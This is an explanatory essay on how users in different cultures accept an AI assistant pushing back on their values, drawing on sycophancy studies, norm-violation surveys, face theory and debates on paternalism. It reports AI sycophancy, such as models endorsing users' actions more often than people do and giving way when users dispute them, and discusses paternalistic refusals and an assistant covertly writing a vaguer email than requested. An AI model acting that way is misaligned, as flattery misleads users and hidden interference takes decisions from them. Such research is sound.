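# Cultural Variation in When Users Accept an AI Assistant Pushing Back on Their Values

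## What value pushback is and what it means to accept it

People all over the world use AI assistants such as ChatGPT and Claude, but a small number of companies decide how the assistants behave, including how they respond to users' values. For example, a user might ask for help with a plan, and the assistant might answer that the plan is unfair to somebody, or that it puts family duty too far above personal freedom, or the reverse. Psychologists and survey researchers can study whether people in different societies accept this pushback on different terms, but whether a company can justify one worldwide policy for it is an ethical and political question. Few researchers have directly measured acceptance across countries, so most claims about it have to be inferred from related evidence, such as studies of how people take criticism from each other.

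*Value pushback* is a reply in which an assistant questions, criticises or declines to serve a value that the user has expressed. For example, an assistant might push back on a user who wants a message telling their 24-year-old sister that duty requires her to turn down a job abroad and care for their parents. It might also push back on a user who wants a message telling their parents that the monthly money will stop. Neither request appears illegal or dangerous. The first puts the family's claims ahead of a personal one, and the second does the reverse.

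Correcting a fact is different from pushing back on a value. Suppose the first user adds that the contract would keep the sister abroad for five years without leave, when it actually allows a month at home every year. An assistant that points this out has not challenged the user's view of the duty. *Can Generative AI help people navigate Radical Moral Disagreements?* (2026) describes a prototype in which an AI agent argues with a user from an opposing set of values. The agent is instructed to make the same distinction by working out whether the two sides disagree about an empirical question, such as whether X causes Y, or about which moral commitments come first. Actual replies often mix the two. "A paid carer could come in on weekdays" is information, but in this conversation it also suggests to the user that the sister might go.

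Safety refusals are also separate from value pushback, at least in clear cases. An assistant that declines to explain how to break into a bank's network does so because the instructions could cause harm, and it would decline whatever the user's convictions were. The distinction is less clear when a request raises concerns about both harm and values. For example, a message threatening to hide the sister's passport would violate a safety rule and also draw an objection about her freedom.

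*Localization* means adapting an assistant to a country's language, law or norms, and it can involve leaving things out. OpenAI's *Making AI work for everyone, everywhere* (2026) commits the company to flagging any content that ChatGPT omits because of a legal requirement. Each response would state what type of information was removed and why, without disclosing the content. Such an omission is not a judgement on the user's values, but a user could easily mistake it for one without the label.

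### A scale of replies

An assistant has more choices than helping or refusing. Here are five possible replies to the request about the sister.

| Step | Sample reply |
| --- | --- |
| Comply | "Here's a draft: 'I know what this offer means to you. But Mum and Dad can't manage alone any more, and looking after them is our duty. Please turn it down and stay.'" |
| Comply with a comment | The same draft, then: "One thought before you send it. This asks her to carry alone a duty that you describe as belonging to both of you." |
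| Reframe | "You want your parents to be looked after, and that matters. It may be a question of how the family manages it together, rather than of which job she takes. Shall I write something that asks her to plan it with you?" |
| Criticise | "I don't agree that duty requires this. She's an adult, and it's unfair to tell her she owes your parents her career. I can still draft the message if you want it." |
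| Refuse | "I won't write a message telling your sister she has to give up this job. That decision is hers." |

*Reframing* means acknowledging the user's value while offering another way to see the matter. *Refusal* means declining all or part of a request, with or without a reason. A bare "I can't help with that" would leave the user guessing which value the assistant objected to. The order is rough. In the table's example of criticism, the assistant offers to write the message, while in the reframing it suggests a different message instead, so a user in a hurry might prefer the criticism.

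Any of the five could be an assistant's *default*, which is how it behaves when neither the user nor a business deploying it has asked for anything else. Designers can err towards *overrestriction*, which is blocking or lecturing users over legitimate requests, or towards *sycophancy*, which is agreeing with users or flattering them where disagreement is warranted. Two families might reach opposite conclusions about what is "legitimate" or "warranted" in the sister's case.

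The replies above that push back do so in favour of the sister's freedom or of sharing the burden. An assistant could as easily push back on the request about the parents by appealing to duty: "They supported you for twenty years and may have nothing else to live on. Is it right to stop without warning?" Comparing an assistant's responses to both requests helps to identify what it is doing, which one response alone could not show. If it objects to the message to the sister but readily drafts the one to the parents, it leans towards personal choice; if it does the opposite, it leans towards family obligation. If it objects to both, it may be siding with whoever is absent from the conversation. In both cases the objection protects someone other than the user, so neither is an example of *paternalism*, which is interfering with a person's choice, without consent, for that person's own good.

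Plain compliance is not neutral either. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (Cheng, Lee and colleagues, 2025) points out that when a user writes "I think X. What should I do?" and the model offers suggestions without questioning X, the reply can work as an implicit endorsement. (To stay conservative, the paper's main figures count only explicit endorsements.) *Who's in Charge?* (Sharma, McCain and colleagues, 2026) used an automated analysis of 1.5 million Claude conversations and found some users who asked for word-for-word scripts for personal messages, appeared to send them as written, and came back for the next one. A few later regretted messages they had sent, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". Fewer than one in a thousand conversations had severe potential for this sort of harm. But the paper also argues that an assistant that substitutes its own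 value judgements for the user's, however kindly meant, risks disempowering that user. On this view, the first and fourth replies in the table can both go wrong, for related reasons.

### Four kinds of acceptance

*Acceptance* is a user's favourable response to pushback. It takes at least four forms: finding the pushback appropriate, trusting the assistant, continuing to use it, and changing one's mind. A user can show one without another. For example, a user might agree that the comment about shared duty was fair but still send the original draft, or might discard the draft and phone the sister to congratulate her but never use the app again.

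Experiments confirm that these kinds of acceptance don't always occur together. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, had 200 people in the United States discuss three policy questions with an assistant: content moderation on social media, a four-day working week, and a ban on single-use plastics. Each person was randomly assigned one of four versions of the same model. One was told to judge claims on their merits and disagree respectfully where appropriate, two were told to be mildly or strongly agreeable, and the last had no special instructions. On a five-point scale, the disagreeing version averaged 3.66 for respect, against 4.47 for the most agreeable one. It also scored lower on trust than the version without instructions, 3.73 against 4.26. Yet opinions shifted about equally often, in 36.1% of discussions with the disagreeing version and 37.7% with the uninstructed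 one. Participants' confidence in their opinions fell more often after talking to the disagreeing version (13.9% of discussions against 3.6%), though the test across all four versions narrowly missed significance after correction for multiple comparisons.

In the live experiment by Cheng and colleagues, 800 participants each discussed a real conflict from their own lives, over eight rounds, with a model instructed to treat their conduct either as morally acceptable or as unjustified and morally unacceptable. Those who talked to the critical version rated its answers lower, trusted it less and were less inclined to use it again for similar questions. They were also readier to apologise or make amends, and about one point less convinced, on a seven-point scale, that they had been in the right. Every participant talked to one version or the other, so the experiment can't show how much of that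 one-point gap came from criticism lowering people's certainty and how much from flattery raising it.

So approval ratings don't show whether pushback persuaded people. Neither experiment compared countries. Naveed and Fain's experiment is also only indirect evidence about values, because policy discussions mix facts with principles, and because it did not vary disagreement separately from warmth and tone, so people may have disliked the way the disagreement was expressed more than the disagreement itself.

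*Perceived legitimacy* is people's belief that the assistant is entitled to push back, which surveys can measure in different cultures. *Normative legitimacy* is whether the assistant is in fact entitled to push back, which requires an argument to establish. A user might agree that a criticism was correct and still question whether a program is entitled to make it. Philosophers call a critic's entitlement to criticise a particular person *standing*, and treat it as a separate question from whether the criticism is right.

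Approval data alone cannot settle the normative question. Sharma and colleagues found that users gave a thumbs-up more often than average to conversations with moderate or severe potential to distort their beliefs, values or actions. If approval conferred entitlement, those conversations would be among the assistant's most legitimate. (The researchers allow that the ratings might reflect a real and lasting wish to defer, which would make the case harder.) Companies also make normative arguments that a poll of users cannot directly test. In *Our approach to the Model Spec*, a 2026 post about its published rules for model behaviour, OpenAI argues that its models should not choose which instructions to obey according to its own view of what is good for society, because that would put the company in the position of "adjudicating morality at a very broad level".

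### Country, language and culture

Researchers often use country, language or culture as a stand-in for one of the others, but each matters to an assistant in a different way. Country determines which laws apply. The assistant can see which language the user writes in, but Spanish or Arabic alone covers many countries. It can infer culture, meaning the norms a person has absorbed about what people owe each other, only from what the user writes. A Tamil speaker in Toronto may live under Canadian law, type in English and hold her grandmother's views on parents. If an assistant softens its criticism in one language, that doesn't show whether users in any particular country want it softened. *Claude’s values across models and languages* (Anthropic, 2026) found such differences between languages and listed geographic region as a separate factor still to be studied.

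The best-known way to compare cultures is a rough scale from *individualism* to *collectivism*, which measures how far a society puts personal choice or group obligation first. On that scale, the request about the sister sounds collectivist and the one about the parents individualist. These labels are useful, but in *Rethinking AI Cultural Alignment*, Bravansky, Trhlik and Barez (2025) bring together research showing that such country scores oversimplify, that people act on nominally identical values in very different ways, and that values shift over time. Duty to parents may mean living with them in one family and sending money home in another. In the second family, the sister could take the job and still fulfil her duty by sending part of her salary home every month. A national average also can't explain a disagreement between siblings who share a country, a language and a childhood.

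The same researchers asked GPT-4o, an OpenAI model, to answer 72 two-option survey questions as someone from the United States, China, Japan or India would, and compared its answers with what people there had told pollsters. The match depended on how they asked. For China, it was 0.60 when the model picked an option straight away and 0.68 when it reasoned first (higher is closer). The uncertainty ranges overlap and only one model was tested, so these numbers are suggestive at most. They also measure how well a model imitates a population, not how people react to a model. Still, they are a reason to distrust any single score for how well an assistant fits a country.

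### How often assistants push back

The largest published count comes from Anthropic, the company that makes Claude. In *Values in the Wild*, Huang, Durmus and colleagues (2025) began with 700,000 Claude conversations from one week of February 2025 and kept the 308,210 (44%) in which a good answer depended on judgement or personal circumstances. To protect privacy, Claude models rather than people read the conversations. For each one, a model recorded the values the user and the assistant expressed, then chose one of seven labels for how the assistant responded to the user's values.

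| Label | Share of the judgement-based conversations |
| --- | --- |
| Strong support | 28.2% |
| Mild support | 14.5% |
| Neutral acknowledgment | 9.6% |
| Reframing | 6.6% |
| Mild resistance | 2.4% |
| Strong resistance | 3.0% |
| No user values to respond to | 35.7% |

Reframing and both kinds of resistance together total 12%. That is a little under a fifth of the conversations where the user had expressed a value, and about 5% of the original 700,000, assuming the factual conversations contained no reframing or resistance. Reframing was disproportionately common in conversations about mental health and relationships, which include both family requests.

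These labels fit the five-step scale only loosely. Mild resistance, such as steering an aggressive marketing plan towards something more ethical while still helping with it, is close to complying while adding a comment. Strong resistance covers criticism as well as refusals of every kind. Since it mostly occurred when users asked for hacking techniques or other content likely to break Anthropic's rules, much of that 3.0% must be safety refusals. The rate of outright refusal over values alone is probably well below that.

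The classifier also makes errors in the other direction. Six reviewers checked a sample of 80 conversations and agreed with the response label 90% of the time, but they struggled to distinguish degrees of support or resistance. They noticed that the classifier tended to record "strong support" whenever a user asked for persuasive, value-laden text, such as a message to a sister about duty. In one of the paper's examples, from a public collection of ChatGPT conversations, a user who was certain that Islamic law forbids currency trading asked for a text saying so. The assistant twice declined to take a position, set out the views of scholars on both sides, and recommended asking a qualified scholar. The classifier labeled this neutral acknowledgment, but the user might well have called it pushback.

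The rates also depend on what users ask for. Claude 3 Opus showed strong resistance in 9.5% of its conversations, compared with 3.0% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, the model behind most of the main sample. But people used Opus far more for academic and creative writing. When Huang and colleagues compared creative writing alone, the gap slightly reversed, with strong resistance in 7.9% of Opus conversations and 9.4% of those in the main sample. These models are now several generations old, and newer ones also differ from each other. Anthropic found Opus 4.7 more inclined than Sonnet 4.6 to challenge users' assumptions, so it would be unwise to apply the 2025 percentages to any current assistant.

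Anthropic's more recent *How people ask Claude for personal guidance* (2026) examines too little pushback. It sampled a million conversations from March and April 2026, filtered them to about 639,000 from unique users, and identified roughly 38,000 in which someone asked what they should do in their own life. A Claude model then judged each one for sycophancy, based on whether the assistant was willing to push back, held its position when challenged, gave praise in proportion to merit, and spoke frankly regardless of what the user hoped to hear. It found sycophantic behaviour in 9% of the conversations overall, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

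Users' resistance seems to make Claude more sycophantic. People disputed what Claude told them in 21% of relationship conversations, compared with an average of 15% in other domains, and the sycophancy rate was 18% in conversations with such disputes and 9% in those without. Anthropic used these patterns to build training scenarios. On relationship guidance, Opus 4.7 showed half the sycophancy of Opus 4.6 in a test that made each model continue real conversations in which earlier versions had already given in. Much else changes between model generations, and Anthropic does not claim to know how much of the drop came from the new training data.

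A sycophancy rate of 9% does not mean that Claude pushed back in the other 91% of conversations, since many of them may have contained nothing to push back on. Measuring sycophancy also requires a standard for how much agreement is too much. Cheng and colleagues, who found that eleven models endorsed users' actions about 50% more often than people did, took their human answers from popular Reddit replies and advice columnists, and they say these probably reflect American norms. Anthropic's grader was another Claude model, applying the company's idea of frankness. Many people would share that idea when a user tells a one-sided story about a partner. It is harder to say how frank an assistant should be with a believer who asks whether a dream was a sign, and the published results are not broken down by country or religion, so they don't show whether believers themselves would call Claude's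 replies to such questions sycophantic.

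## How societies differ on who may correct whom

Societies have different rules about who may criticise whom. In some families, an uncle can tell a grown nephew that he is neglecting his parents, but a neighbour would give offence by saying so. Users may bring similar expectations to an AI assistant. However, nearly all the research on these rules concerns people correcting people, so it is only indirect evidence about how users respond when an assistant challenges their values.

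### Confronting a stranger

The broadest evidence comes from *Perceptions of the appropriate response to norm violation in 57 societies* (Eriksson, Strimling and colleagues, 2021), which surveyed 22,863 people, about four-fifths of them students and most of them in large cities. For each of ten scenarios, participants rated how appropriate the behaviour was, and then how appropriate each of four responses would be: making an angry remark to the offender (verbal confrontation), talking to someone else about the offender (gossip), avoiding the offender in future (ostracism), and doing nothing.

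One scenario was an animation of a figure using up a resource it shared with others. Four described behaviour that was out of place: listening to music on headphones at a funeral, sleeping in a restaurant, singing in a library, and reading a newspaper at the cinema. The other five described reactions that might themselves be too harsh. Two of these reactions were physical, one against the figure who had used up the shared resource and one against someone who had insulted a man's mother. In the last three, somebody reprimanded, spoke badly of, or avoided a rude person.

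The researchers measured verbal confrontation using ratings of an angry remark as a response to the first five scenarios, adjusted for how bad people thought the behaviour was. They measured physical confrontation by averaging the ratings of the two scenarios involving physical confrontation. Because the methods differ, the two averages aren't directly comparable. A country's attitude to one is also a weak guide to its attitude to the other, since the correlation between them was only 0.14, with an uncertainty range that includes zero.

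In almost every country, the worse people thought the behaviour was, the more appropriate they found it to confront, gossip about or avoid the offender, and the less appropriate they found it to do nothing. This pattern was clearest for verbal confrontation. Countries differed more in which response they preferred. Doing nothing was rated highest in 31 countries and an angry remark in the other 26. Among the other responses, an angry remark was rated highest in 39 countries, gossip in 17, and ostracism only in Thailand.

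Eriksson and colleagues then compared these ratings with other measures of each country. In the table, a positive number means people found the response more appropriate in countries that scored higher on that measure. *Power distance* is how far a society accepts unequal power.

| Response | Individualism | Power distance | Median income |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Physical confrontation | −0.61 | 0.69 | −0.67 |
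| Verbal confrontation | −0.37 | 0.34 | −0.36 |
| Ostracism | −0.37 | 0.36 | −0.37 |
| Gossip | 0.43 | −0.43 | 0.58 |
| Doing nothing | 0.48 | −0.51 | 0.45 |

In the table, people in more collectivist countries were readier to approve of confrontation, and people in more individualist ones were readier to approve of gossip or of letting the matter go. This runs against the common assumption that collectivist societies avoid confrontation for the sake of harmony. The link was strong for physical confrontation, but an assistant can only use words. For verbal confrontation, individualism accounts for about 14% of the differences between countries, and the uncertainty range for the correlation runs from −0.63 almost to zero. Verbal confrontation also had no clear relation to how strict a country's norms were or how equal its men and women were, although physical confrontation did. Richer countries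 tend to be more individualist, so the correlations can't show whether wealth or individualism matters.

*Cultural variations in perceptions and reactions to social norm transgressions* (Chen-Xia, Betancor and colleagues, 2023) found a similar but small difference among 398 people from the United Kingdom, Spain and China. Participants imagined seeing somebody damage street furniture, drop litter or jump a queue, and rated on a nine-point scale how far they would express disapproval to that person. The Chinese average was 6.11 and the British 5.65. All three groups thought the behaviour equally uncivil, but the Chinese participants felt more discomfort at it and judged the offender more immoral. The Spanish average was 6.15, about the same as the Chinese, even though Spain falls well between the other two countries on the individualism scale the researchers used, so individualism can't be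 the whole explanation. The results also rely on a single question about what people thought they would do.

Participants in both studies judged how to treat a third person, usually a stranger misbehaving in public. They were not asked how it felt to be corrected themselves. A man who approves of telling off a queue-jumper may still resent a remark about how he treats his sister. At most, these results support the claim that collectivism by itself is no reason for an assistant to avoid pushing back.

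Emotions also affect what people find appropriate. *Anger and disgust shape judgments of social sanctions across cultures* (Andersson, Vartanova and colleagues, 2024) analysed answers from 17,774 people in 56 countries, collected in the same project as the 57-country survey. Participants read about five norm violations and ticked the emotions they felt after each one. Those who felt anger or disgust were more likely to approve of confrontation and ostracism, and slightly more likely to approve of gossip. In 54 of the 56 countries, anger predicted approval of confrontation better than disgust did.

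This link between feeling and judgement was stronger in societies that value individual autonomy, which Andersson and colleagues measured by asking what children should learn at home. Choosing independence and determination raised a society's score, and choosing obedience and religious faith lowered it. They think people in low-autonomy societies look more to tradition and religion, while people elsewhere consult their own feelings, though they admit it's unclear whether any religious authority has a view on the scenarios they used. If they are right, a critic might do better in low-autonomy societies by appealing to a shared rule, and elsewhere by getting the listener to feel that something is wrong. However, nobody in the study was judging their own conduct, and people are seldom angry at themselves for a message they are about to send.

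### Saving face

Theories of *face* help explain why somebody might rebuke a stranger but say nothing to a colleague. Face is the self-image a person wants others to respect. In *Politeness* (1987), the linguists Penelope Brown and Stephen Levinson distinguished *positive face*, the wish to be approved of, from *negative face*, the wish to act without interference. Telling a user that his message to his sister is unfair threatens his positive face, while urging him to send a different one threatens his negative face.

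Brown and Levinson proposed that speakers estimate how serious such a threat is by adding up three things:

W = D + P + R

In politeness theory, how threatening a remark is depends on the social distance between speaker and hearer, the hearer's power over the speaker, and how much of an imposition the remark counts as in their culture. As the threat grows, speakers move from plain statement to friendly softening, then to deference and apology, then to hints, and finally to silence. A mother can tell her son that his shirt is dirty, but a junior clerk who notices the same thing about a director will probably hint at it or keep quiet. On this theory, people everywhere make the same kind of calculation but assign different values to these three factors.

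Other linguists doubted that the two wants are universal. Yoshiko Matsumoto argued in 1988 that Japanese speakers are less concerned with protecting a private territory than with acknowledging their place in relation to others. Gu Yueguo argued in 1990 that a Chinese host who presses a guest to stay for dinner is not normally imposing, although the theory would count this as a threat to the guest's freedom. If they are right, "It's your decision, of course" may soften a criticism less in Japanese or Chinese than in English.

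Communication scholar Stella Ting-Toomey's face-negotiation theory predicts that members of individualist cultures mostly protect their own face and deal with conflict directly, while members of collectivist cultures also protect the other person's face and are more inclined to avoid the conflict or give way. Some evidence fits this prediction, including a survey of 1,792 people in which those in India and Thailand were more likely to avoid a conflict or give way, and those in Ireland and the United States were more likely to try to dominate it.

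But the difference is not fixed. Sanchez-Burks, Lee and colleagues argue that the gap between East Asians and Americans in how indirectly they speak is wider at work than outside it. Zhu's master's thesis, *Cross-cultural differences in giving critical feedback*, surveyed 200 people in the United States and 184 in China and even found that the Chinese participants were more willing to give critical feedback. They valued feedback more, saw less harm in giving it, and expected no more damage to the relationship than the Americans did.

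These results may conflict less than they seem to, if people protect face mainly when they have a relationship to lose. The same person might be blunt with a stranger who jumps a queue but careful with a colleague. This is a guess, because neither the 57-country survey nor the comparison of Britain, Spain and China varied how well people knew the offender.

### Advice that nobody asked for

Most value pushback is unrequested advice. A user who asks for help wording a message to his sister hasn't asked whether he should send it. Societies differ a good deal in how they treat such advice, and the differences don't neatly follow the individualism scale.

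The best-known contrast is between Russians and Americans. In *Let Me Tell You What to Do* (2012), the psychologists Yulia Chentsova-Dutton and Alexandra Vaughn found that Russians give advice more often than Americans do and treat it as an ordinary part of being supportive. In *‘Advice’ in English and in Russian*, Wierzbicka (2012) links this kind of difference to language, arguing that the English word "advice" and its closest Russian counterparts have different meanings that go with different social norms. In a research project described on the grants website Grantome, Chentsova-Dutton and Erina MacGeorge hypothesized that advice has the greatest downsides for the recipient in cultures that prize independence and competence, as in North America, and in those concerned with face and harmony, as in East Asia. They also hypothesized that advice might be more welcome where people expect to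 solve practical problems together, as among Russians and African Americans.

Tavakoli (2013) reports a similar contrast between Canadians and Iranians. The Canadians asked for advice less often and felt more pressure from advice they hadn't requested. This finding is closer to an assistant user's experience than most of the research because it concerns the people receiving the advice.

In Japan, people's willingness to offer support depends heavily on whether they have been asked for it. Hashimoto, Ohashi and Yamaguchi (2022), in *Solicitation matters*, had 118 Japanese and 52 American students imagine that somebody close to them was under great stress. If the person had not asked for support, 33% of the Japanese students and 88.5% of the Americans said they would give it, but the difference disappeared if the person had asked. Hashimoto and colleagues think Japanese people hold back because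 they expect unrequested help to embarrass the recipient. The American figure is consistent with Morling, Uchida and Frentrup (2015), who describe support among European-American students in *Social Support in Two Cultures* as frequent and freely offered, even for minor problems. Both studies concern support, and people who welcome sympathy they did not ask for might still object to being criticized.

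Japan cannot represent all of Asia either. *Interpreting a Helping Hand* theorizes that Asian Americans may find unrequested support reassuring because it confirms that they belong, whereas having to ask could strain the relationship. *Did you really need to ask?* accordingly predicted that students in Singapore would offer support unasked and that Americans would more often wait for a request. This prediction is nearly the reverse of what Hashimoto and colleagues found when they compared Americans with Japanese students.

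Advice also differs between India and China, though both count as collectivist. Psychologists asked people to write advice for a friend who had seen her cousin's husband having an affair and didn't know whether to tell the cousin. American participants tended to say what they would do and leave the choice to the friend. Chinese participants tended to set out options that depended on the circumstances, such as whether the cousin already knew. Indian participants tended to tell the friend what to do. An assistant that always ends with "but only you can decide" follows the American pattern, and an Indian user might find it evasive.

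In another comparison, participants' view of the adviser affected their willingness to follow advice more in China than in the United States, though in both countries the content of the advice had more influence than its source.

### Traditions that make correction a duty

Surveys show what people approve of but seldom why. Ethical and religious traditions give reasons, and they often set conditions that a critic must meet. They are a guide to the arguments available to users, but they don't show what any particular Chinese, Muslim or liberal user will accept.

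**Confucian remonstrance.** Classical Confucian writers expected children to honour their parents and ministers to serve their rulers, but they did not think this always meant obeying them. In the *Classic of Filial Piety*, a disciple asks whether a son who follows all his father's orders is a good son. Confucius sharply rejects the idea. He says that a son must *remonstrate* with his father, or protest to him, when the father is about to do wrong, and that a minister must do the same with his ruler.

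Confucian texts give different advice on how to correct a parent, a ruler or a friend. In the *Analects*, a collection of sayings by Confucius and his followers, Confucius advises a child to remonstrate gently with parents, and to stay respectful and uncomplaining if they don't listen. According to the *Book of Rites*, a minister should leave a ruler who has ignored him three times, while a son in the same position should follow his parents in tears. Zixia, one of Confucius's disciples, says a critic needs the ruler's trust first, or the ruler will take the criticism for slander. With a friend, Confucius recommends giving honest advice and stopping if the friend won't hear it.

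Early Confucians disagreed about whether family members should correct each other. Mencius, in the fourth century BCE, thought that fathers and sons should leave moral criticism to friends, because reproaching each other would drive them apart. Xunzi, in the following century, held that a son should follow what is right rather than follow his father. A user who is considering objecting to something his parents have done could find support in Xunzi for speaking up and in Mencius for staying silent. Neither passage gives strangers a role in this kind of correction.

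**Islamic sincere advice.** *Nasiha* is sincere advice given for the good of the person who receives it. In a well-known report in the collection *Sahih Muslim*, the Prophet Muhammad says that religion is nasiha, and that Muslims owe it to God, to his book and messenger, to their leaders and to ordinary believers. So, unlike Confucian remonstrance, it isn't confined to protest by a subordinate. Scholars commonly recommend giving it in private. Ibn Rajab, a fourteenth-century scholar, wrote a short treatise on the difference between advising people and shaming them.

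Nasiha overlaps with a more forceful duty, to command right and forbid wrong. The theologian al-Ghazali, who died in 1111, set out its conditions in *The Revival of the Religious Sciences*. The person who corrects must be a sane adult, a Muslim, and able to act. The wrong must be happening now, evident without spying, and known to be wrong rather than a matter on which qualified jurists differ. Even a son may correct his father by informing him, counseling him gently, or going as far as pouring away his wine, but he may not insult, threaten or strike him.

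Scholars disputed several of these points. Some said that only an upright person could correct others, and al-Ghazali replied that if critics had to be free of sin, nobody could correct anyone. Some required the ruler's permission, a condition he rejected. The Qur'an contains both a call for people who command what is right (3:104) and an instruction to believers to look to their own souls (5:105), and commentators have had to reconcile the two.

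Al-Ghazali's condition about disputed questions is relevant to the earlier case of a ChatGPT user who was certain that Islamic law forbids currency trading. Because scholars disagree about this, the condition would count against rebuking someone who trades. It would still allow explaining the disagreement, which is roughly what the assistant did.

Liberals are often reluctant to comment on how other people live, but John Stuart Mill's *On Liberty* (1859), the classic liberal text on the subject, recommends more such comment. Mill argued that society may not compel adults for their own good, but he thought it proper to reason or plead with them. He also regretted that good manners made it so hard to tell people frankly that they were at fault.

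Thomas Nagel argued in *Concealment and Exposure* (1998) that people with very different values can live together partly because they leave a great deal unsaid, and that airing every private disagreement makes common life harder. Feminist liberals have argued that silence about private life also does harm. Susan Moller Okin argued in *Justice, Gender, and the Family* (1989) that people are treated justly or unjustly within families, and that political philosophers had been wrong to overlook this. Somebody persuaded by Nagel might think that an assistant should write the message to the sister without comment, while somebody who agrees with Okin might want it to ask why the caring falls to her and not to her brother.

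### What an assistant lacks

Whether people will accept a correction often depends on their relationship with the critic, the relative rank of the two, whether the correction is private, and whose conduct is at issue. An AI assistant is at the greatest disadvantage on relationship and rank.

An AI assistant isn't the user's relative, friend or fellow believer, and their shared past is at most a record of earlier conversations. Months of accurate answers could perhaps meet Zixia's condition of trust, but trusting an assistant about tax forms is different from trusting it about one's parents. A friend's criticism is also believable partly because the friend risks the friendship by speaking up, and an assistant takes no such risk.

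An AI assistant's rank is unclear because it takes instructions as a subordinate does, yet is better informed than most users on most subjects. A user who sees it as a servant might find its pushback impertinent, while one who sees it as an expert might expect it to speak plainly. This uncertainty could matter more in some countries than in others, since approval of confrontation was higher in countries that accept unequal power. However, Eriksson and colleagues did not vary the critic's rank.

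An assistant can follow the usual recommendation to give nasiha in private more easily than many human critics can, because most of its conversations have no audience. It can therefore criticise a user without shaming them in front of others. The privacy is incomplete, however, if the company stores the conversation or an employer can read it.

An assistant hears only one side, but it can usually tell from the request whose conduct is at issue. The messages to the sister and the parents both concern how the user treats someone else, so they resemble the norm violations in the surveys more than a question about the user's own diet or savings would. But the messages are family matters, while the surveys were about libraries and queues. Someone who thinks strangers may speak up for a person being wronged in public may still think that what a brother writes to his sister is none of a stranger's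 business.

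## How societies differ on overriding a person for their own good

An uncle who tells his nephew that he is making a mistake still leaves him free to make it. Overriding the nephew would mean taking the decision out of his hands on the grounds that this is for his own good. Societies differ on when parents, doctors and governments may do this, and users might judge an assistant's refusals by similar standards. This is an inference, because most of the research concerns families, hospitals and public policy rather than AI.

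### When a reply is paternalistic

The philosopher Gerald Dworkin, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Paternalism*, sets three conditions for an act (or an omission) to be paternalistic:

1. It interferes with another person's liberty or autonomy.
2. That person has not consented to it.
3. The only reason for it is a belief that it will improve that person's welfare, or otherwise promote their interests, values or good.

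Suppose the sister from the earlier example herself asks the assistant to write an email turning down the job abroad, because she believes her place is with her parents. If the assistant refuses because it predicts she will regret staying, its motive is her own good, and she hasn't consented unless she earlier asked it to stop her from giving in to her family. If it refuses because the company behind it fears bad publicity, the refusal isn't paternalistic, although she may not be able to tell the difference.

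It is harder to say whether the refusal interferes with her liberty. Dworkin describes a father who doubts that one of his children can handle money, so he leaves that child's share to a sibling to spend on the child's behalf. The child had no legal claim to the money, so the father does not seem to have interfered with anyone's liberty. A company could argue that nobody has a claim to a chatbot's help with an email either.

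Dworkin also distinguishes *weak* paternalism, which interferes with the means people choose when those means are likely to defeat their own ends, from *strong* paternalism, which interferes because their ends are supposedly mistaken. If the sister is staying only because she wrongly thinks the contract forbids visits home, correcting her serves an end she already has. But an assistant that obstructs her when she is staying because duty matters more to her than a career is overruling her end. Pushback on values concerns ends, so when it becomes interference, it will usually be strong paternalism.

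### From remonstrating to refusing

In *On Liberty*, Mill distinguishes between arguing with adults about their choices and compelling them to choose differently. This distinction helps to sort an assistant's replies. One of his reasons for it was that other people's interest in a person's well-being is "trifling" compared with the person's own, except in cases of strong personal attachment.

A comment, a reframing or a criticism does not cross this line, because the sister can read it and still send her email. In an earlier version of his entry, *Paternalism* (2002), Dworkin likewise treated information and good arguments as the normal contrast to paternalism.

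But some replies look like remonstrance and interfere more than an open refusal would. If the assistant quietly wrote a vaguer email than she had asked for, hoping the employer would keep the offer open, she would have no reason to look for help elsewhere. Dworkin counts lying, and withholding information a person has a right to, as clear cases of interference. The problem grows when an assistant sends emails itself. *When History Overrides Intent* (2026) argues that having the final say over whether to use an AI's output does not by itself give a user control over the action the AI carries out.

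Other philosophers define paternalism more broadly. *Internal and External Paternalism* includes interference with a person's decision-making, which might cover an assistant that repeats its objection every time a user edits a draft. Some writers define paternalism by distrust of another person's judgement rather than by interference, so even an argument can be paternalistic. People may have this distrust in mind when they call a polite comment patronising.

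Refusal is the hardest step to classify. Mill thought people could decline to help with choices they disapproved of, avoid someone's company, or keep their optional favours for others. But he was defending an individual's freedom to act on a low opinion of somebody, and it is debatable whether a business with hundreds of millions of customers can claim the same freedom.

How much a refusal matters depends on what else the user can do. If the sister can open a different assistant, or write the email herself in ten minutes, a refusal hinders her very little. It would hinder her more if the employer read only German, she couldn't write it, and her workplace blocked every assistant except one. Access to assistants from five companies would give her no more choice than access to one if all five companies had the same rule.

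### Whose decision it is

On an *individual* account of autonomy, people govern themselves when they decide by their own values, free from others' control. Relatives may advise them, but the decision is theirs alone. People form their values and make their decisions within families, friendships and communities, and on a *relational* account those ties are part of governing oneself.

Relational accounts of autonomy differ on whether to defer to families. The bioethicist Ruiping Fan argued in 1997 that East Asian medical ethics gives decisions to the family, while Western ethics gives them to the patient. The feminist philosopher Marina Oshana has argued that someone whom others dominate lacks autonomy even if she is content with her position. Fan's view would count against an assistant that second-guesses a family's decision, while Oshana's might support one that asks whether the person affected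 could have said no.

The two accounts conflict most clearly in cases like that of a woman who asks an assistant to write to her father's hospital, requesting that the oncologist speak to the family first and not tell her father that he is dying. The assistant declines and says that her father has a right to hear it himself. On the individual account, the assistant has protected the father from his children's paternalism. On the family-centred version of the relational account, a company's software has interfered with a family's usual way of settling a painful matter, to which the father may have tacitly agreed.

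The father's own wishes matter a great deal here, but the assistant can't ask him. Blackhall, Murphy and colleagues (1995), in *Ethnicity and Attitudes Toward Patient Autonomy*, warn that insisting on individual choice when it conflicts with a patient's deepest values may be another form of "doctor knows best". They recommend that doctors ask patients whether they want to hear the news and make the decisions themselves or leave both to their relatives, and then respect the answer, rather than simply defer to their families.

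In *Moving Past Individual and “Pure” Autonomy*, Igel and Lerner (2016) describe a half-century shift in Western medical practice from doctors deciding for patients, to deciding in partnership with them, and more recently to an approach centred on the family. They stress that this last change is not meant to hand power back to clinicians.

### Who should hear the diagnosis

Blackhall's team interviewed 800 people aged 65 or over at 31 senior centres in Los Angeles County, 200 from each of four ethnic groups. The interviewers came from the same backgrounds as the participants, and every Korean American and Mexican American participant chose to speak Korean or Spanish. The interviews were about a patient whose cancer has spread and can't be cured.

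| Group | Doctor should tell the patient the diagnosis | Doctor should tell the patient that they will probably die | Patient should decide about life support |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| European American | 87% | 69% | 65% |
| African American | 88% | 63% | 60% |
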